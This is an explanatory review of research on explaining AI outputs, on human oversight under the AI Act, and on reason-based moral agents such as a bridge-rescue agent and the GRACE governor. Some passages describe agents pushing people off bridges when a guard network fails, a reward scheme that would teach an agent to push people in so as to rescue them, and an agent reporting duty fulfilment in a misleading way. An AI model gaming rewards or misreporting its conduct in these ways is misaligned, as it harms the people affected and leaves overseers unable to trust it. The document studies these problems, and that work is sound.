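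### When the stated reason is not the real one

The most serious objection concerns the fifth step. A neural network may produce its output without anything that counts as reasoning. If it does reason, the process may be spread over so many numerical weights that nobody can find it, or be too complicated for a person to follow. An explanation such as "she has too little experience" could then have been made up after the output was produced.

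Baum and his co-authors raise these difficulties themselves. They reply that people's explanations of their own actions are useful even though they also simplify a far more complex process. They use the word "reason" for any information that plays the right part in determining an output, so the software need not be aware of it. To find such reasons, they suggest building a simpler model that gives much the same recommendations as the original for similar applicants. An existing method called LIME does something like this. If it shows that an image classifier answered "wolf" because of the snow in the picture, the user has found a fault in the classifier. *The Reasons of AI Systems*, by Schmidt, Baum and colleagues, argues that it can be fitting to explain an AI system's output by the system's own reasons.

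The comparison with people helps against the charge of oversimplification, but a simple explanation can also be false. Suppose that, among applicants like April, those from one district tend to lack a certain language certificate. A simple model that uses only the district would then give nearly the same recommendations as one that uses only the certificate. If the real software uses the district but Herbert reads that April lacks the certificate, he will reject her with a clear conscience. He would have been better off with no explanation, because he might have stayed suspicious. Baum and his co-authors require an explanation to name information that really contributed to the output. Matching recommendations can't establish that, so someone has to change only the district and see whether the recommendation changes.

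### Explanation by mechanism

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability carry out such interventions inside the network. *Modular Arithmetic* (Bäumel, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2025) uses them to find out how language models add and subtract. The work was part of two projects, ToCERTAIN and TRAILS.

The researchers mainly studied two versions of the model Llama 3 and one of OLMo 2. These models handle a number such as 347 as a single unit of text, so they have to produce a three-digit answer all at once. The researchers wanted to know whether the models still work out the hundreds, tens and units separately.

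The researchers first gave the models 1,000 additions and 1,000 subtractions without carrying, and recorded the activity of individual neurons. For each neuron they calculated a Fisher score, which compares how much its activity differs between groups of problems with how much it varies within a group. A neuron belongs to the units group if, for example, it responds similarly to all problems with 7 + 1 in the units place and differently to the rest.

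A high score shows only a correlation, so the second step was an intervention. The researchers ran the model on two sums, 347 + 231 = 578 and 261 + 512 = 773, and copied the activity of the units neurons from the second sum into the first. If these neurons produce only the last digit, the model should now answer 573 to the first sum.

The models often switched to the predicted answer. In the smaller Llama model, the same operation on the hundreds neurons raised the probability of that answer from 0.23% to 45.79%, and the model switched to it in 68.5% of 200 pairs. The effect was weaker elsewhere, with the lowest rate, 7.5%, for the tens digit in subtraction in the larger Llama model. All these figures come from the best of seven cut-offs for admitting a neuron to a group, so they show the method's most favourable results. The groups were also large. For addition in the smaller Llama model,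 together they contained about 60% of the neurons in each layer.

The researchers then tried sums with a carry. They took the units activity from 347 + 415, where 7 + 5 makes 12, and put it into 347 + 231. The answer moved mainly towards 572, which has the new last digit but no carried 1, rather than towards 582. The models therefore seem to work out the carry somewhere else. The researchers did not find where, and the study did not cover multiplication or division.

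A bookkeeper who has to approve a total cannot tell from any of this whether it is right. The neurons produce a digit in the same way whether or not the invoice behind the sum is genuine, and a calculator is a quicker check. Hiring is a harder case because there is no agreed list of sub-tasks for judging whether an applicant is suitable. For addition, the researchers knew the correct digit in every place and could look for neurons that tracked it.

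Knowing a system's mechanism can still show where it is likely to fail. In *The Lookahead Limitation*, Bäumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025) trace a model's addition errors to a rule of thumb: the model looks only one digit ahead to decide whether there will be a carry. This usually works with two numbers, because the carry is uncertain only if the next digits add up to 9, as random digits do in 10% of cases. With three numbers the incoming carry can be as large as 2, so the carry is uncertain for sums of 8, 9, 18 or 19, which make up 20% of cases. A bookkeeper who knows this will check long columns of figures more carefully than sums of two numbers. Herbert would benefit from both kinds of explanation. Reasons help him with April's application, and an intervention inside the software could show whether those reasons affected the result.

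### Four conditions of effective oversight

Good explanations are not enough if Herbert has no authority to overrule the software. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), including Baum and Langer, therefore asked what else an overseer needs, in work partly funded by ToCERTAIN. They see reducing risk as the main purpose of oversight, and call an overseer effective if and only if that person meets four conditions. In each of the following cases, the overseer fails to meet just one of them.

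- **Causal power** is the ability to make a real difference to the system or its effects. A recruiter notices an unfair rejection and clicks "override", but the company's mail server sends the rejection letter regardless.
- **Epistemic access** is sufficient knowledge of the situation, including what to do about a risk. Another recruiter is attentive and has a working override, but the screen shows her only a score of 41, and she has no means of telling that it is unfair.
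- **Self-control** is the ability to decide on any available course of action and carry it out. A factory supervisor sees a robot swing towards a colleague, knows that the stop button works and wants to press it, but freezes in panic.
- **Fitting intentions** are the aims that suit the role, above all the aim of reducing risk. A racist who oversees university admissions understands the software perfectly and uses his override to push down applicants of colour.

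Sterz and colleagues illustrate a lack of self-control with someone who supervises a fleet of driverless vehicles and becomes so bored that his mind wanders. This example is more realistic than the panicking supervisor, but it isolates self-control less well, because a person who has stopped paying attention soon lacks knowledge too, and in practice the conditions often fail together.

Anyone who meets the first three conditions is morally responsible, on the view of responsibility that underlies the argument about Herbert. Sterz and her co-authors conclude that effectiveness is moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. The argument about Herbert therefore covers only part of what makes oversight effective. The racist admissions officer is fully responsible, so his victims have someone to blame, but his oversight does not protect them, and an explanation of the software would only make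 him better at harming them.

The definition also exposes a problem with Herbert's job. He is supposed to find the best candidate for his company and to protect applicants from unfair treatment. If these aims conflict, his intentions may fit only one of the two roles. Requiring him to justify himself in a report each time he overrules the software could make matters worse, because he may stop overruling it.

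The definition doesn't set a threshold. It calls for "sufficient" knowledge, meaning enough to achieve the purpose of the oversight, so after any accident an investigator could say that the overseer must have known too little. Sterz and her co-authors defend the vagueness because a film service and a hospital need different levels of oversight, and they leave open how much is enough in each. An inspector can use the four conditions to decide what to check, but needs another source for the threshold.

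### What Article 14 requires

Under Article 14 of the AI Act, providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. This oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The provider builds some oversight measures into the system and identifies others for the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to put in place.

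The fourth paragraph lists what overseers must be able to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. They must be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations, monitor its operation and interpret its output correctly, which are all matters of epistemic access. They must also be able to disregard or reverse an output and stop the system safely, which takes causal power and self-control. Remaining aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output, involves both epistemic access and self-control. For remote biometric identification, two competent people must also, as a rule, separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

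Article 14 contains almost nothing on fitting intentions. The Act regulates conduct and relies on penalties to encourage compliance, so the racist admissions officer could have everything that Article 14 requires. Other laws, such as those against discrimination, would have to deal with him. The list in Article 14 is also uneven. It describes a stop button in concrete terms but doesn't define "properly understand", and it mentions only one of many psychological biases. It covers interpreting the output but doesn't mention the input, although a recruiter who doesn't know that the software misread a CV can't judge the score.

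### Testing whether oversight works

Sterz and her co-authors reviewed research on whether people catch a machine's errors and found mixed results. Overseers often miss the mistakes of a system that usually works well, and sometimes overrule it when it is right, but in other studies operators did find errors. Practicing with deliberately faulty outputs or forming an opinion before seeing the machine's answer can help, though not consistently. In one promising arrangement, the system proposes a set of answers that contains the right one with a known probability. If the set has only one answer, the system proceeds alone; otherwise a person chooses from the set. On certain tasks, this produced more accurate decisions than letting the person choose freely.

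People don't catch errors reliably, so someone has to check whether a given overseer does. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares two ways of doing so. In the first, an auditor uses a checklist to ask whether there is a stop button and whether the overseer has been trained and told about automation bias. This takes few resources, but a recruiter who sat through a ten-minute presentation and still approves every recommendation would pass. The second is an experiment in which overseers work with the system for a set time and the tester records which errors they catch.

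Such an experiment has to count false alarms as well, because an overseer who rejects every recommendation catches every error. Langer and Baum, with Nadine Schlicker, had applied signal detection theory to oversight in 2024, and this theory offers a suitable measure:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

Here z converts a rate into the corresponding point on a standard normal curve. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong. One overseer overrules 40 of the wrong ones (80%) and 95 of the 950 right ones (10%), for a d′ of 2.12. A second overrules 45 of the wrong ones (90%) and 380 of the right ones (40%), for a d′ of 1.53. The second overseer catches more errors but is worse at telling good recommendations from bad.

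Experiments to test human oversight can take longer than expected. By Hoeffding's inequality, a tester needs 185 planted errors to estimate an overseer's hit rate to within 10 percentage points at 95% confidence. To avoid making the overseer suspicious, the tester might plant an error in only 1 application in 20. The overseer then has to review 3,700 applications, which takes 308 hours at five minutes each. The calculation assumes that trials are independent, but people get tired and learn. The result may not apply to another company, and it is unclear how often to repeat the test after updates or staff changes.

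Langer, Lazar and Baum suggest combining checklists and experiments, for example by running an experiment when a checklist leaves doubts. That would save money, but it would miss the recruiter who approves everything, because the checklist raises no doubts about her. A small experiment on a random sample of overseers would be more likely to find her. Langer, Lazar and Baum also warn that without concrete standards almost any arrangement could count as compliant, since a company can always argue afterwards that its form of oversight was the best possible. Baum's Oxford colleague Johann Laux has written about automation bias in the AI Act.

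Some errors have no agreed definition, so standards will not remove every difficulty. For example, to test whether a recruiter notices unfair recommendations, the tester has to deliberately include some, and must first choose between definitions of fairness that can conflict.

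## Artificial agents that act on moral reasons

A robot that meets someone in its path may have to act before any person can step in. Baum's group on Responsible AI and Machine Ethics is trying to build agents that take moral considerations into account themselves. *Acting for the Right Reasons* (2024), by Baum, Dargasz, Felix Jahn, Timo Gros and Verena Wolf, sets out the basic design.

The agent learns its task by reinforcement learning, but it may only choose actions that fit the moral reasons it recognises. A normative reason is a fact that counts in favour of an action, just as the fact that someone is drowning counts in favour of rescuing them. Engineers developed components called shields to keep learning systems out of dangerous states. Here, a shield enforces moral duties by removing the actions that would go against the agent's reasons, and the agent picks the remaining action with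 the highest expected reward.

The running example is set on a small grid. A narrow bridge joins a northern and a southern shore, and the agent has to carry a package across as fast as it can. People wander about, and some fall into the water and drown unless the agent pulls them out. If the agent steps onto a bridge square where someone is standing, it pushes that person into the water.

### Why not moral rewards or fixed rules?

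Baum and colleagues object to teaching the agent morality the way it learns delivery, with points for each rescue and deductions for each push. They argue that this assumes that numbers can express moral worth and that someone knows how to weigh it against fast delivery. The agent could also give no better justification for its actions than its expected score.

In the master's thesis *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (Saarland University, 2025), Dargasz adds that the points resolve moral conflicts implicitly. Whether the agent would push one person in to save several depends on which total is higher, even if nobody has ever considered that case. Giving points for each rescue would probably even teach the agent to push people in so that it could pull them out.

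Emery Neufeld and co-workers instead used a "normative supervisor", which checks a trained agent's actions against a prepared set of rules. This gives designers control over priorities, but they have to foresee every rule before the agent starts work. Baum and colleagues begin with an empty rule set and let the agent add rules as people correct it.

Dargasz also argues that rewards tie an agent to consequentialism, the view that only the results of actions matter morally, and that fixed rules tie it to deontology, which judges actions by whether they keep to certain duties. Reasons are meant to leave the choice between the two open. That is doubtful for the agent Dargasz built, because once it has learned a ranking of its reasons, it follows that ranking whatever the results, much as Neufeld's agent does. The two agents differ mainly in how they acquire their rules.

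### Horty's logic of reasons

A moral reason can be overridden by a stronger one, whereas in ordinary logic, if "someone is on the bridge" implies "wait", no further fact can cancel the conclusion. Baum and colleagues therefore use a logic by the philosopher John Horty, whose default theories have three parts, ⟨W, D, <⟩. W contains the known facts. D contains default rules of the form X → Y, where X is a reason and Y is the action it favours. The relation < ranks the rules, and δ < δ′ means that δ′ takes priority over δ.

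The bridge agent needs two rules:

- **b:** someone is on the bridge → wait
- **d:** someone is drowning → rescue

A scenario S is any set of rules that the agent might act on. Horty classifies rules by their status in a given scenario. Below, Prem(δ) is the premise of rule δ, Conc(δ) is its conclusion, and ⊢ means "implies".

| A rule δ is | if | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| triggered | its premise follows from the facts and the conclusions of S | W ∪ Conc(S) ⊢ Prem(δ) |
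| conflicted | the facts and the conclusions of S imply the opposite of its conclusion | W ∪ Conc(S) ⊢ ¬Conc(δ) |
| defeated | a triggered rule δ′ of higher rank contradicts it | δ < δ′ and W ∪ {Conc(δ′)} ⊢ ¬Conc(δ) |
| binding | it is triggered, and neither conflicted nor defeated | |

A scenario is proper if it contains exactly the rules that are binding in it. An ideal reasoner would act on a proper scenario.

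### The bridge example step by step

Suppose the agent stands at the northern end of the bridge. Someone is on the square in front of it, and someone else is drowning near the far shore. The agent knows both rules but has no ranking between them.

1. It reads off the two facts and adds them to W.
2. It looks up which next moves could begin to fulfil each duty. Only a move south begins the rescue, and waiting allows every move except that one. The two duties share no move, so the agent adds to W that it can't do both.
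3. It tests every set of rules, as in the table below. Without a ranking, {b} and {d} are both proper.
4. It picks one at random, so that it doesn't get stuck between them. Say it picks {b}.
5. The shield removes the move south. The agent chooses among the remaining moves and stays where it is.
6. A "moral judge", who may be a person or a program, objects that the agent should have rescued someone because that person was drowning.
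7. The agent already has rule d, so it only adds the ranking b < d.

| Scenario | Binding rules without a ranking | Binding rules with b < d |
|---|---|---|
| empty | b and d | d |
| {b} | b | none |
| {d} | d | d |
| {b, d} | none | none |

From then on {d} is the only proper scenario in this situation, and the agent always goes to the rescue. If the two duties don't conflict, both rules bind and the agent fulfils both duties.

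Baum and colleagues call an action justified if the agent's reasons support it, but they do not say which choice is right in such a dilemma. They assume that a good judge will teach the agent good reasons. Until then the standard is weak, since an agent without rules can ignore a drowning person without violating any of its own reasons. The judge corrects the agent only after a violation, so the agent would not help the first drowning person it encounters. This kind of learning therefore belongs in a simulation. Dargasz also suggests giving the agent some initial reasons that many ethical theories support.

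### Contradictory corrections

When the judge names a duty and a reason, the agent adds the matching rule if it lacks it. It then ranks this rule, δ_new, above every rule in S*, the scenario it had acted on:

new ranking = old ranking ∪ {δ_new > δ : δ ∈ S*}

The algorithm adds rankings but never removes them. Suppose a second judge thinks it worse to push someone in than to let someone drown. After watching the agent attempt a rescue, this judge says that it should have waited because someone was on the bridge. The agent now ranks b above d as well as d above b. Each rule defeats the other, so only the empty scenario is proper. An empty scenario removes no actions, so the agent treats the dilemma as if nobody were there and may push one person in while ignoring the other. Further corrections don't help, because each one ranks a rule above the members of the chosen scenario, and the empty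 scenario has no members.

Baum and colleagues concede that human feedback may be inconsistent, but they leave that problem to later work and plan to start with an automatic judge that never contradicts itself. Even a consistent judge can lead the agent to adopt conflicting rankings. Suppose the agent knows only the rescue rule and hurries to a drowning person through a flower bed, although an equally short path leads around it. The judge's feedback is that it should have kept off the flowers because someone planted them. The agent could have followed both rules, yet it ranks the new one above the rescue rule. Next time, the only quick way leads through the flowers. The agent stays off them, and the person drowns. The judge's values haven't changed, but its feedback is now that the agent should have gone to the rescue. This adds the opposite ranking, and the two rules defeat each other.

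Dargasz's version of the algorithm fills in implied rankings, so if one rule outranks a second and the second outranks a third, the first outranks the third. This saves the judge some corrections but spreads a mistaken ranking to more rules. It would be safer to rank a new rule only above the rules that conflicted with it in the case at hand, and to let later corrections replace earlier ones.

The 2024 design also requires people to label each state by hand with the morally relevant facts. A real robot would have to tell a drowning person from a swimmer before it could apply any of the logic. People must also list by hand, for every state and every duty, the moves that could begin to fulfil that duty. Baum and colleagues call learning this list a challenge for future research.

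### Dargasz's experiments

The 2024 paper contains no experiments. Dargasz built the agent and tested it, mostly on maps of 7 by 7 squares, and replaced the hand-made list of moves with neural networks. Rescue is a moral goal, so a network trained only for rescues takes over when that duty applies. The second duty, which in the thesis is not to push anyone off the bridge, is a constraint. The delivery network therefore stays in control while a guard network flags moves likely to push someone off, and the shield blocks those moves. A program that ranked rescue first served as the judge.

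In the main test, one person crosses the bridge and another walks along the southern shore until they fall into the water. After 100 episodes of correction, the agent had learned both rules and the ranking. Over 1,000 test episodes, it delivered every package and rescued someone in all 631 episodes in which anyone ended up in the water. It detected a conflict between its duties 44 times and pushed someone into the water 44 times.

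Dargasz compared it with an agent that learned by multi-objective reinforcement learning, which gives separate rewards for delivery, rescue and not pushing and combines them into one score. A method by Manel Rodriguez-Soto and co-workers calculates how much weight the moral rewards need for the highest-scoring behaviour to also be the morally best. This agent did better, delivering every package and making a rescue in all 874 episodes where one was needed, without pushing anyone. It had learned that the drowning person would survive if it waited one step for the bridge to clear. It had also learned where the walker would fall in, and went there beforehand.

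Dargasz replies that the second agent had adapted to one particular map. A real robot would not know how long someone can stay afloat, and a judge who doesn't know either can reasonably prefer an immediate rescue. That is a fair criticism of this agent, but training on maps with varying drowning times might produce one that weighs the risk. Dargasz recommends a comparison with such an agent but could not make it with Rodriguez-Soto's method, which requires an environment without randomness. The main test therefore shows that the reason-based agent adopted the judge's ranking and acted on it, but not whether the ranking was good.

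The separate networks made some changes easier to handle. When Dargasz moved the place where people fell in, the reason-based agent made a rescue in only 99 of 396 episodes and the other agent in 61 of 791. The reason-based agent needed a new rescue network, but for the other agent Dargasz had to recalculate the weight of the moral rewards and train a new agent. On a map of 9 by 9 squares with three bridges, that calculation ran past a two-hour limit, while the reason-based agent made a rescue in 568 of 577 episodes.

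The agent did worse when Dargasz changed a map with two bridges by moving the person blocking the left bridge to the right one. In 1,000 episodes it pushed someone off a bridge 438 times without detecting any conflict. Its rules still forbade this, but the guard network had been trained with the person on the left and failed to detect the danger. With a new guard network the agent pushed nobody, but it reached its destination only 586 times until Dargasz also retrained the delivery network. The agent can act wrongly even when its reasoning is correct, so a guarantee about its conduct would also need statistical tests of its networks.

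The networks also did not carry out the duties as the judge intended. The judge wanted the agent to stay off an occupied bridge, but the guard had only learned to prevent actual pushes. The judge expected the agent to rescue people in the order they fell in, but the rescue network went to the nearest person first. Correcting the agent's reasons can't remove such differences, because the agent already had the reasons the judge wanted. Dargasz proposes using human feedback to shape the networks' rewards as well.

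### Consequences and probabilities

The agent's ranking does not depend on how likely an action is to succeed. To test the effect, Dargasz put the agent in the dilemma 1,000 times at each of three levels of drowning risk. A collision on the bridge now pushed the other person into the water only half the time.

| Risk of drowning at each step | Pushes | Successful rescues |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 456 | 761 |
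| 11% | 458 | 719 |
| 30% | 450 | 413 |

Dargasz sees an advantage in this steadiness. A reward-trained agent might suddenly change its behaviour when the risk rises from 10% to 11%, a difference with little moral significance. At a 30% risk, however, the steadier agent pushed people in more often than it completed a rescue. Dargasz accepts that this invites the old charge that deontology is fanatical, meaning that it keeps to a rule even when the result is a catastrophe.

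By a rough calculation, at a 10% risk per step, waiting one step would lower the share of successful rescues from about 76% to about 68% (0.761 × 0.9). If the bridge cleared in that time, waiting would remove a 46% chance of pushing a second person into the river. The agent may pull that person out, so the two figures don't measure equal harms, but many judges who knew both figures would tell the agent to wait.

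Dargasz discusses two remedies. The first lets the agent count a rescue as good enough when its expected reward exceeds a threshold. The agent could then wait and still report that it was fulfilling its duty to rescue, which might mislead people who take that duty to mean hurrying. The second uses an extension of Horty's logic in which default rules can rank other rules. One such rule could give waiting priority whenever a later rescue would still be likely enough to succeed. The second remedy is better because it makes the threshold part of a stated reason that people can inspect and dispute. In both, Dargasz wants the judge's feedback to set the threshold, rather than the programmer.

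### The agent in Baum's taxonomy of alignment

In 2025 Baum proposed a taxonomy that sorts work on alignment by aim, scope and constituency. The aim is the kind of norm a system should meet, such as safety, morality or the law. The scope is either outcome, meaning the goals a system pursues, or execution, meaning how it pursues them. The constituency is the individual or group the system should be aligned with.

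The bridge agent is meant to act morally by the standard its judge teaches, but whether it is also safe depends on the definition of safety. Baum counts a system as safe to the degree that it avoids harmful malfunctions in its intended and foreseeable uses. The 44 pushes in the main test followed from the design, so they would not count against the agent's safety, but the 438 pushes on the altered map would. Dargasz uses a broader definition, under which even a morally required push is arguably unsafe. A certifier would have to choose between these definitions before deciding whether the 44 pushes were a defect.

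The agent's scope includes both outcome alignment and execution alignment. Dargasz assigns the duty to rescue to outcome alignment, because the agent has to adopt a new goal temporarily, and the duty not to push to execution alignment, because it only restricts how the agent delivers its package. The constituency in the experiments was individual, consisting of a single programmed judge. Dargasz would like people to replace this judge, perhaps a group that includes ethicists. A group would make the constituency collective, and the agent would then need a way to handle disagreement among judges.

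### From delivery agents to language models

*Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE* (Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues, 2026) extends the design to almost any kind of agent, including those that run on language models. Dargasz and Baum are co-authors, and ToCERTAIN and MAC-MERLin helped fund the work. GRACE, short for "Governor for Reason-Aligned ContainmEnt", has three modules. The Moral Module applies the default rules and passes on the permitted types of action, such as reporting a risk. The Decision-Making Module contains the original agent and proposes a concrete step, such as dialling a number. The Guard checks that step and can refuse it. A Moral Advisor, who may be a person or a committee, takes over the judge's role.

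Jahn and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary therapy assistant, which they do not mean as a recommendation to use AI in therapy. The assistant starts with a rule to protect private data and a higher-ranking rule to follow a patient's explicit wishes. A patient writes that they are going to the park and will hurt themselves. The location is private, so the assistant does nothing. The advisor objects that it should have reported a foreseeable harm, and the assistant adds a rule to report such harm and ranks it above privacy. Later a patient sends the same message and asks the assistant not to intervene. The rule about wishes now conflicts with the rule about reporting, and neither ranks above the other. GRACE permits either action and leaves the choice to the Decision-Making Module.

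In the 2024 design, the agent would have chosen at random. GRACE lets the agent weigh the actual danger, but it also leaves a grave moral decision to the part of the system that the other modules are meant to restrain. Calling in a person would be safer in a case like this. The ranking problem has also grown, because the new rule now ranks above every rule triggered in the criticised case, including any the agent had not acted on.

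The Guard's task is harder than that of the shield on the bridge. It can easily refuse a call to a number that doesn't belong to an emergency service, but to protect private data it must determine whether a sentence reveals a patient's location. Jahn and colleagues accept that in some settings such checks can only be probabilistic. They refer to two proof-of-concept implementations by Dargasz, one for reinforcement learning and one for language models, and are developing a full open-source version. They plan to use it to measure how much the moral rules reduce performance, how reliably an agent follows them, and how well it uses advice from real human overseers.
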